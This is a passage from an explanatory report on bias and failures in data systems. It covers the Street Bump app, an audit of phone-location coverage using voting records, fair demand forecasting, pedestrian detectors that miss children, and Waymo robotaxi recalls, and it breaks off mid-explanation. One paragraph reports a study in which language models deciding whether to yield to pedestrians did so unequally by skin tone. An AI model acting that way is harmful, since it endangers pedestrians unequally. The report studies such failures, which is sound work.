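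This account comes from a former project manager, but other sources support parts of it. Moskowitz (2012), in *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston*, reports that 25 city employees tested the app by turning it on whenever they drove. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, writing in InvestSMART's *Who can we trust in the big-data future?*, credits Boston's officials with a concerted effort to deal with the gaps and warns that less careful officials might miss them. Boston therefore foresaw the risk with Street Bump, and these sources contain no evidence that the app made repairs less fair.

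The app also exposed a gap in residents' complaints. These were most often about potholes, but most of the bumps came from sunken manhole covers and similar metal fittings. Moskowitz reports that these fittings caused about eight times as many bumps as potholes did, while the City of Boston's *Street Bump* puts the ratio at four to one. The city fixed 1,250 of the worst covers with the utility companies.

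The number of complaints also depends on who reports problems. In Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighbourhood that Data-Smart City Solutions describes as relatively engaged and tech-savvy, reports to the city's 311 service grew by 234%. The increase could reflect worse streets or more active residents. A systematic street survey helps distinguish between the two because it records damage whether or not anyone has complained.

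### Checking phone data against voting records

SafeGraph, a data company, had location data from about 47 million devices in the United States and published hourly visit counts for more than 6 million places. The devices' owners had agreed to share their location with apps for purposes such as navigation or weather, but SafeGraph did not disclose which apps. During the pandemic it gave much of the data away, and its users included the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, California's governor and several cities.

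SafeGraph had checked its own data for bias. It guessed each phone owner's home area from where the phone spent most nights, assumed that the owners in each area had the same racial mix as its residents, and found that the resulting national totals matched the census well. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, point out that this method assumes much of what it is meant to test. About 52% of Atlanta's residents are African American, but African Americans may own a different share of the phones in the data. The Texas audit described earlier relied on a similar assumption. National totals can also hide local errors, and some small areas had four times as many devices as residents.

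Polling places allow a better check because voting records provide an independent count of visitors, along with their age and race. Coston and colleagues used records of who voted in person on the day of North Carolina's 2018 general election. They matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places, about a fifth of the state's total. They left out schools, where ordinary traffic varies too much from day to day.

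People also visit polling places for reasons other than voting, so the researchers subtracted the average traffic on the days before and after the election. Suppose SafeGraph recorded 30 phones at a church on election day, 8 the day before and 12 the day after. Ordinary traffic is about 10 phones, which leaves about 20 belonging to voters. If 1,000 people voted there, the data covers 2% of them.

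The real data were noisy. Polling places with 20 extra phones had from about 300 to 2,300 voters, so coverage ranged from roughly 7% down to 0.9%. Still, places with more voters tended to have more extra phones. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.38.

Coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 (rank correlation −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). Both correlations are weak, so Coston and colleagues tested whether they came from the buildings rather than the voters. They repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays and found that the correlations for both age and race were more negative on election day than on any of those weekdays.

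Looking at age or race alone can understate the gaps in coverage. Polling places with more non-white voters also tended to have younger voters, so the better coverage of young people partly hid the worse coverage of non-white people. Coverage was lowest at places with many voters who were both older and non-white.

To see how this would affect policy, Coston and colleagues divided the polling places at the median for age and for race. They then compared how a health department would distribute supplies, such as masks, if it used SafeGraph's counts with how it would distribute them if it used the true number of voters.

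| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Of 10,000 masks, polling places with older and more non-white voters would get about 1,300 instead of 2,100, even though both groups faced a higher risk from COVID-19. The result would be similar if officials put testing sites at the busiest places. At a given SafeGraph rank, a polling place with 10 percentage points more voters over 65 had a true rank about 47 places higher among the 558 polling places.

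These figures show what could have happened, not that any health department distributed masks this way. They also describe places rather than individuals, so it is unclear whether older people are themselves less likely to appear in the data or live in rural areas where poor reception affects everyone. Either way, a policy based on visit counts would give those areas too little.

Smartphone ownership probably explains part of the age gap. In 2019, 96% of Americans aged 18–29 owned a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65. Ownership explains much less of the racial gap, because the rates were 82% for white people, 80% for Latinos and 79% for African Americans. People may also differ in which apps they use and whether they share their location, but nobody outside SafeGraph could test this without knowing which apps supplied the data.

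Voting is an unusual activity, but Coston and colleagues think it unlikely that some older people leave their phones at home when they vote and carry them on other days. The voters were older and whiter than the general population, and the researchers suggest that the gaps could be larger in the general population. The audit is hard to repeat because polling places change at every election and somebody has to match much of the data by hand.

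### Newer audits

Some recent datasets include information about their coverage. *Time Profile of U.S. Neighborhoods* (2025) uses phone data from another company, Advan, and publishes the ratio of phones to residents for census tracts, counties and states. Researchers can use these ratios to see where coverage is low, but a tract's ratio does not show which residents are missing.

In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) tested whether one source of phone data can substitute for another. They compared data from Facebook and from Veraset, which combines data from many apps, with the 2020 census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Facebook's coverage was 10 to 100 times higher than Veraset's, and it was more even because it hardly depended on a municipality's size.

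In the Veraset data, coverage was roughly proportional to population raised to the power 0.35. A municipality with ten times as many residents as another would therefore have about 2.2 times the coverage (10^0.35) and appear about 22 times as large in the raw counts. In the Facebook data, the power was 0.03, so the same difference in population would mean only 7% more coverage.

Gaps in coverage also clustered geographically, especially in the Veraset data. Veraset scored 0.62 and Facebook 0.28 on a scale where 0 means neighbouring municipalities are no more alike than chance would suggest and values near 1 mean they are very similar. A single national correction would therefore leave whole regions over-counted or under-counted. Digital access and material resources best predicted the gaps in Veraset's data, while the make-up of the population mattered more for Facebook's, so a correction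 that works for one source may not work for the other.

### Fairer forecasts of demand

Operators often use past trips to decide where to send vehicles, so they can turn gaps in the data into gaps in service. In Chicago, where fares per mile also differ between neighbourhoods, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, compared forecasting errors in disadvantaged and privileged areas. They measured each error as a percentage of local demand:

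(actual orders − predicted orders) / actual orders

A positive figure means the forecast was too low. Suppose a model predicts 95 orders in a busy area that has 100, and 7 in a quieter area that has 10. The busy area has the larger error when measured in orders, 5 compared with 3. As percentages, the errors are 5% and 30%, which better reflects the share of the quieter area's passengers the operator failed to plan for.

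Zheng and colleagues built a neural network that gives more weight to nearby areas with similar populations, based on characteristics such as income, race and car ownership. They also added a training penalty for the difference in average percentage error between disadvantaged and privileged areas. They report that the network was more accurate than the best existing models for both groups, and that adding the penalty largely closed the gap in percentage error.

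Fairness therefore did not require accepting less accuracy than earlier models had achieved. The penalty may still have reduced accuracy, since the better network could have more than offset the loss. To measure any loss, an operator should compare the same network with and without the penalty.

The study is also limited because it counts orders as demand. Its data leave out people who stopped opening the app because no car ever came. A model could therefore have equal percentage errors everywhere and still send too few cars to their neighbourhood.

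Zhao and Luo (2026), in *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, try to correct for bike-sharing data that can understate need in poor neighbourhoods. In Manhattan, the richest fifth of neighbourhoods had 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth had 6.3. A lack of nearby stations, the cost of riding and lower use of the technology could all reduce trips in poor areas. A model that treats trips as a measure of need would recommend fewer new stations there, which would keep future trips low.

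New stations have no past trips to learn from. Zhao and Luo therefore train their model to forecast without trip histories by hiding those of a random 15% of existing stations in each round. They also penalize differences in predicted demand per resident between areas above and below the city's median income. In tests in New York and Seattle, they report more accurate forecasts than existing methods produce and a smaller gap between income groups.

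Treating recorded trips as need ignores people who have no station, but the penalty's assumption of equal demand per resident may also be wrong, for instance where one area is full of offices and another is full of homes. Accuracy scores cannot show which assumption is closer to real need, because they compare forecasts with recorded trips. A forecast that correctly included unserved riders would score as less accurate, like the forecast of 12 at the station with 5 bikes.

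Zhao and Luo make the policy choice more explicit when they rank sites for new stations. Their method adds a fixed bonus to the predicted demand at each site in a poorer area. With a bonus of 20 trips, a site in a poor area with a forecast of 45 trips ranks above a site in a rich area with a forecast of 60. A city has to choose the size of the bonus, but residents can see it and argue about it.

### More data, better weights and privacy

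Collecting more of the same data makes estimates less noisy but does not remove coverage bias. Suppose a town has 4,000 residents under 65 and 1,000 over 65, and a company has location data from 200 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones. One day, 20 of the tracked younger people and 6 of the tracked older ones visit a clinic, so older people make up 23% of the recorded visitors. If the company doubles its panel by recruiting through the same apps, that percentage will probably stay about the same.

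Reweighting can correct for the underrepresentation of older people without data from more phones. Each younger person in the data represents 4,000/200 = 20 residents, and each older person represents 1,000/20 = 50. The 20 younger and 6 older clinic visitors in the data then represent an estimated 20 × 20 + 6 × 50 = 700 visitors, of whom 43% are over 65. Applying the same weight to everyone would give an estimate of 591.

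This works only if the town knows the recorded visitors' ages, which SafeGraph's published counts did not include. The people in the data also have to resemble the people missing from it. If older residents without smartphones are in poorer health and visit the clinic more often, the estimate of 700 is still too low. Small groups are also a problem, because one more older visitor in the data raises the estimate by 50, and a group with nobody in the data cannot be weighted.

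Coston and colleagues add that separate corrections for age and race are unlikely to account for the especially low coverage of places where many voters are both older and non-white. Gaps can also depend on the time of day, and *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (2026) uses surveys of how people spend their time to correct for them. All of these weights require outside data, such as a census or a survey.

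Recruiting the missing people would fill the gaps more directly, but they would lose some privacy. Crawford cites a study of 1.5 million mobile users in Europe in which four points of reference could identify 95% of people. Removing names from location data therefore protects people very little. The White House report also warns that investment in combining datasets is many times greater than that in technology to protect privacy.

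Companies can reduce this risk by publishing only totals for each place, but that makes bias harder to detect. SafeGraph's totals protected individuals, but Coston and colleagues could not use them to test whether older individuals were missing. An independent auditor could check the detailed records for bias without making them public, although the company would still hold the data.

A small amount of a different kind of data is often more useful than a large amount of the same kind. Someone at the clinic door can count every visitor, including those without phones, and does not need to know where they live or go next. Boston's inspectors covered streets that volunteers might have missed, without tracking any residents. Even complete tracking of bike trips would miss censored demand, because the seven people who found no bike made no trip.

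## Pedestrian detectors that miss some people more often

A driverless car uses software called a pedestrian detector to find people in its camera images. When researchers tested eight detectors on street photographs, they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The first results also showed a large gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, but that gap almost disappeared in the revised study.

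### How a detector learns and how researchers score it

Engineers train a detector on photographs in which labellers have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The detector is a neural network that outputs its own boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss function penalizes missed pedestrians, boxes around other things and badly placed boxes. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the examples.

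Researchers then test the detector on new photographs. They count a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box enough. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector's box has the right width but stops at the knees, covering only the top 70% of the labelled box, the overlap is 0.7. That passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.75.

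The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed pedestrians / (missed pedestrians + detected pedestrians)

The miss rate depends on how much confidence the researchers require before they count a detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a small version of YOLOv12, from a widely used family of fast detectors. It missed 20% of pedestrians when they required a confidence of at least 0.25, and 62% when they required at least 0.75. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

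### The 2019 test of skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was an early attempt to measure how pedestrian detection differs by skin tone. The researchers used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and divided pedestrians into two groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight. Labellers disagreed too often about small figures, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

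The study scored eight detectors by average precision, which rewards finding people without raising false alarms. At the strict overlap threshold of 0.75, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the looser threshold of 0.5, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found the two groups about equally well, and most of the gap at 0.75 came from how precisely they placed their boxes.

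The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues estimated that chance in who appeared in the images could shift a detector's score by up to 17 points for darker-skinned people and 8 points for lighter-skinned people. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They saw the same pattern in several detectors and in a larger set of images, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, although detectors tested on the same people do not provide independent samples.

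### Eight detectors and 20,000 pedestrians

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran a much larger test, with eight detectors and 8,311 images from four datasets. Four of the detectors were built for objects in general and four specifically for pedestrians. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, judging by appearance, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. For skin tone, the researchers reused 3,513 labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected.

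The labels covered 19,524 adults and 591 children. In the revised study, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The table comes from a check in which Li and colleagues kept all the children but only a random 80% of the adults; this hardly changed the results.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed |
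|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 13% | 42% |
| RetinaNet | General | 14% | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5% | 26% |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5% | 27% |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36% | 53% |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 38% | 50% |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33% | 47% |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44% | 61% |

Detectors that missed fewer people overall did not have smaller gaps between groups. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people than CSP, but it missed children about five times as often as adults, while for CSP the ratio was only 1.3. Children made up 3% of the pedestrians, so Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate would be under 6%. That figure hides the problem, as the average error did in the earlier example of 1,000 users.

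In the first version, detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often on average. Almost all of that gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the revised version, detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians 0.44 points more often overall, and the difference is not statistically significant by day or by night.

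The revision seems to have corrected a problem with the general detectors, because their miss rates for children changed between versions while those of the four pedestrian detectors did not. YOLOX and RetinaNet originally missed 39% of darker-skinned pedestrians, but at most 5.3% in the revised results at any of three levels of image contrast. The 7.5-point figure still appears in King's College London's press release about the first version, *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

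Low light made every group harder to detect. In the first version of the study, the average miss rate for children rose from 44% by day to 68% at night, and for adults from 22% to 42%. The revised version also found larger age gaps at night, though the night images included only about 70 children. Detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night the miss rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for women, and Li and colleagues do not establish why.

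### Tests of newer detectors

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They compared miss rates by posture and visibility at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The miss rate for people standing with their legs together, who are often waiting to cross, was 6.8 points higher than for people whose legs were apart or bent. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for those facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for those facing away. Side views are especially important because people seen from the side are often crossing.

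Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist. A parked car hides those lower joints, and it can hide most of a small child.

A version of Cascade R-CNN trained for pedestrians missed 5.6% of people, while the three versions of YOLOv12, a newer design, missed 19–23%. The Cascade R-CNN model also had the smallest gaps between postures.

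These tests did not compare ages or skin tones, so they cannot show whether the gaps found by Li and colleagues have shrunk. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, reports that common detectors still have limited ability to recognize children and adolescents. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites recent studies in which children were harder to detect than adults. It also notes that the latest YOLO generation has improved most on small objects and crowded scenes, which might particularly help with detecting children.

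Some newer evidence on skin tone comes from FHIBE, a benchmark for testing bias in computer vision. According to *FHIBE*, a summary of the project, models tended to do better on people with lighter skin, but the results varied by model and task. This general tendency is weak evidence about pedestrian detection because the tasks also included recognizing faces and estimating poses.

### Why detectors miss some people

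One possible cause is too few training examples of darker-skinned people. BDD100K's labelled training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues point out that this imbalance can matter because the detector has less evidence about the smaller group and because that group has less effect on the average loss. More photographs of the smaller group would address the first problem, and giving that group more weight in the loss would address the second.

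King's College London named the shortage of darker-skinned people in training images as a major cause of the skin-tone gap, but most of that gap disappeared in the revision. A shortage of examples is also a plausible reason that detectors miss children more often, but it is hard to check because, as *LTV-YOLO* notes, traditional datasets do not record age. Li and colleagues found that the age gap persisted when they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images. This rules out an effect of the test's unequal group sizes, but it does not test the effect of training data, since the detectors stayed the same.

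The number of training examples cannot fully explain why detectors miss some people more often. In the European images, people with straight arms outnumbered those with bent arms by three to one, but detectors missed those with straight arms more often. If the training images had a similar mix, the detectors did worse on the posture with more training examples.

Children also look smaller. In a simple camera model, a person's height in pixels is:

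height in pixels = focal length × real height / distance

Suppose a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the detector needs a figure at least 50 pixels tall. It can detect a 1.7-metre adult from 34 metres away, but a 1.1-metre child from only 22 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 12-metre difference in almost 0.9 seconds, so the driver or software has that much less time to react to the child.

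Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes, which supports this explanation. They did not compare children and adults of the same height in pixels, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to size. Their 50-pixel minimum also excludes some distant children while keeping adults at the same distance, which could make the measured gap smaller than the gap in real driving.

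Low contrast at night is a weaker explanation for differences between groups. In the revised study, the age gap was 18 to 21 points at all three contrast levels. Wilson and colleagues found higher scores for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people at night, but their night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

Errors in the labels could hide or create gaps. If labellers overlook a half-hidden child, training treats the child as background, and test data with the same omission does not count the miss. Mistakes about age also matter because children are rare in the data. If labellers had wrongly marked 1% of the adults as children, about a third of the 591 "children" would be adults. This would normally make the measured gap too small, unless the mislabelled adults were mostly those who were already hard to see. The two labellers agreed closely, but they could have made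 the same mistakes.

Datasets can also differ in what they count as a correct box. In BDD100K, a person's box often includes an umbrella or suitcase, but in COCO, another common training set, it generally does not. A detector trained on COCO can therefore score lower on BDD100K because it leaves these objects out of the box.

Some of these causes involve distributional shift:

- A shortage of children in training is covariate shift if children are more common on the road than in the training images. If they are equally rare in both, there is no shift, and minimizing the average loss can still serve them badly.
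- Night driving is covariate shift for a detector trained by day. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN trained on CityPersons, a daytime dataset. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, this may explain why ALFNet's miss rate for adults rose from 27% by day to 65% at night.
- Different rules for drawing boxes are concept shift, because the same image has a different correct answer.
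- Small size and mistaken labels need no shift. They cause errors even when the training images match the road perfectly.

### Training for the worst-served group

The bike-sharing operator in the previous section had no record of the riders it failed to serve. A missed pedestrian is still visible in the photograph, so a labeller can record the error and engineers can train the detector to reduce it. Worst-group training minimizes the largest loss of any group instead of the average:

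minimize over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

θ is the detector's settings, and L_g(θ) is the average loss for group g. Each training step finds the group with the largest loss and adjusts θ to reduce that loss.

Suppose adults are 90% of the examples and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far the detector specializes in small figures. Let the loss be θ² for adults and (1 − θ)² for children. Ordinary training settles at θ = 0.1, which is very good for adults and poor for children.

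Starting from θ = 0.1, worst-group training uses the children's loss, whose slope is −2(1 − 0.1) = −1.8. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.18 to 0.28. Children still have the larger loss, and its slope is now −1.44, so the second step raises θ to 0.424.

| Step | θ | Adults' loss | Children's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
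| 2 | 0.424 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The best value is θ = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. The children's loss has fallen by more than two-thirds, but the average loss has almost tripled. If children's small size added 0.3 to their loss at every θ, training would continue to θ = 0.65, where both losses are 0.42. Worst-group training can therefore greatly increase adults' loss when the other group is hard to detect for reasons that training cannot fix.

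A real network has millions of settings, so the groups need not compete so directly. Wilson and colleagues tried the simpler method of giving darker-skinned people a fixed extra weight in the loss. With three times the weight, the score at the strict overlap threshold rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change within the variation between training runs. With ten times the weight, the gap was 5.8 points.

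Training on more relevant images can also narrow one gap between groups while widening another. After Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small YOLOv12 further on CityPersons, the gap between people with legs together and people with legs apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a confidence threshold of 0.75, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

None of these studies trained a detector by the worst-group method, so they do not show how it would affect the detection of children. To use it, engineers would have to know which training examples are children. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports that COCO and similar datasets contain little demographic information. FHIBE's terms do not allow developers to fill the gap by training on its images. Even if the children were labeled, a large network might memorize a few hundred of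 them without getting better at recognizing others.

### From photographs to cars on the road

Carmakers and engineers can reply that a car may still detect a person its camera misses in one image. Many driverless cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, and they track objects over many images. If a detector misses a child in 44% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing the same child in ten consecutive images is 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.03%.

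Misses are correlated across images, though, because a child behind a parked car stays hidden in successive images. If 5% of children are in situations where the detector fails every time, it will still miss at least 5% of them after ten images. Lidar works in the dark and does not depend on skin tone, but it also receives fewer reflections from a smaller body. Extra sensors should therefore help more with poor lighting than with small size, and cars that rely on cameras alone do not get this benefit.

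There is little public evidence on whether deployed cars have the same problem. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, considers it reasonable to infer that they have similar problems, though it acknowledges that companies do not use exactly the software that Li and colleagues tested. The inference is plausible for small size, which affects any camera, but a complete system does not necessarily have the same 20-point gap. A single crash, such as a robotaxi's collision with a child in January 2026, cannot show a difference in rates either. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the distances at which their cars first detected children and adults under similar conditions.

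A car that detects everyone equally well may still treat them unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested driving decisions by general-purpose language models and by models that also process images. Every model's decisions to yield varied with pedestrians' personal characteristics, though the pattern differed between models. Qwen-2.5-VL yielded more often to people with lighter skin, a bias that earlier research had found in American drivers. More sensors would not correct this, because the difference arises when the model decides whether to stop.

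## Robotaxis in conditions they were not prepared for

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Between December 2025 and June 2026, it recalled its driving software three times, after cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Unfamiliar conditions do not explain the school-bus errors well, because school buses run every school day and the violations continued after Waymo's fix.

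### The operating domain

A driverless car's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to be able to drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, calls this the "operational design domain". Its definition in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers limits on place, weather, time of day and type of road. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which means the car does all the driving inside its domain and must stop safely by itself if something goes wrong.

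NHTSA does not approve such systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains. States can require more, and in California a robotaxi company needs permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, which receives formal requests such as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

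Waymo expands in stages. It maps a city, tests there, and then gradually opens the service to more people. In some cities it has gone from mapping to paid rides in a few months, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). When it added freeway trips in November 2025, only some riders could book them at first, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director warned at the time that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can look different there.

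Testing in stages can easily miss rare conditions. Suppose one kind of road closure turns up once every 10 million miles. A company that tests for 1 million miles has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. In late 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it would have encountered that kind of closure about every five weeks.

An operating domain is an attempt to restrict robotaxis to a closed set of conditions in an open world. It works best for conditions that operators can map or forecast. Waymo can exclude a freeway or a day of heavy storms, but it cannot schedule service around a power cut.

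### A blackout across San Francisco

In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled in front of them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions the shutdown only briefly. The details are less certain because they come from a news aggregator. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

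A single dark traffic light is an ordinary fault, but it was unusual for so many to fail at once. As a result, many cars probably sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time. Remote staff respond to a car's requests or give it guidance while it waits, but they do not steer it.

Suppose 600 robotaxis each send one question an hour to a team of 10 people, and each question takes one person 30 seconds to answer. The team receives 10 questions a minute, which keeps only 5 people busy. Now suppose there is a blackout, and every 5 minutes of driving brings each car to a traffic light that is out, where it sends a question. The team can answer only 20 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 30 minutes and spends 25 of those minutes blocking the road.

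Better recognition of unlit traffic lights would not fix this if the cars still had to check with staff before crossing. Waymo would need more staff on call, or cars that could cross without checking.

### Water that the car had detected

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo had to file, describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Head Topics places the event in San Antonio.

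Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 3,791 vehicles because, according to the recall notice, a car on a faster road may slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The cars do not have to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and can update their software remotely.

Navigation apps have sent drivers into floods that the apps had no data about. In this case the car's sensors had detected the water, so the failure was in how the car responded. If a car may lose control in deep water, even a small chance that the water is deep justifies stopping, just as a small chance that a bridge is missing would. But stopping on a 40 mph road is also dangerous, because a driver behind may not expect it. That could be why the fault appeared only on faster roads, though the notice gives no cause.

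Some press coverage has suggested that Waymo overcorrected after its cars had stopped at harmless puddles. This is conjecture, but it would fit the behaviour, since a car that treats less water as an obstacle will hold up traffic less often and enter floods more often. The behaviour would also fit a car that had never learned to stop for water on a fast road, and the recall covers software going back to March 2022.

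Waymo first shrank the operating domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. These restrictions protect people only where the forecast is right. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions were too narrow. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to describe the fix in an amended report.

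### Freeway lanes closed for construction

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists these 13 events and covers 3,871 vehicles.

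According to the recall report, the car may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A failure to recognize the zone could be distributional shift, because signs and cones are arranged differently in every construction zone. Giving too much weight to other hazards is a wrong priority, which training on more images of construction zones would not correct.

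A passenger's account is consistent with either fault. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that entered a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up".

The events came in clusters, which is rare for human errors of this kind. Suppose ten cars approach a confusing closure and each has a 10% chance of driving in. If the cars have human drivers who make mistakes independently, about one car drives in on average, and the chance of seven or more doing so is about one in 100,000. If the cars all run the same software, they may all drive in or all stay out, depending on how the cones are placed that night. The average error rate can be the same in both cases, but on a bad night the cars with shared software put workers in the closed lane in much greater danger.

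Waymo updated its software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and let remote staff help more. But on 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

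On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the Route 101 encounters caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes it calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Thirteen entries in the spring and three more after the fix are hard to describe that way, although they are few compared with the number of freeway trips. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows its corrections work.

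### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, within two blocks of an elementary school. Children were arriving at the school, a crossing guard was nearby, and several vehicles were double-parked. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation.

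Tests of pedestrian detectors have found that they miss children more often than adults, but a camera-based detector cannot find a child who is entirely hidden. The car can only allow for a hidden child by slowing down before one appears. Head Topics gives the car's speed as about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. If a car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph and 3.7 metres from 10 mph, so only the slower car would stop in time for a child who appears 5 metres ahead.

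NHTSA is therefore asking whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, not just whether it kept to the speed limit. None of the conditions was rare. A careful human driver might also have hit the child.

### Why cars drove past school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers have to stop and wait. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA showed a Waymo stopping for such a bus and then driving around it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then passed the extended stop arm on the other side of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

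The Austin school district in Texas reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the start of its school year. In one case, the car drove on while a student was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its software contains features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, events could go as follows:

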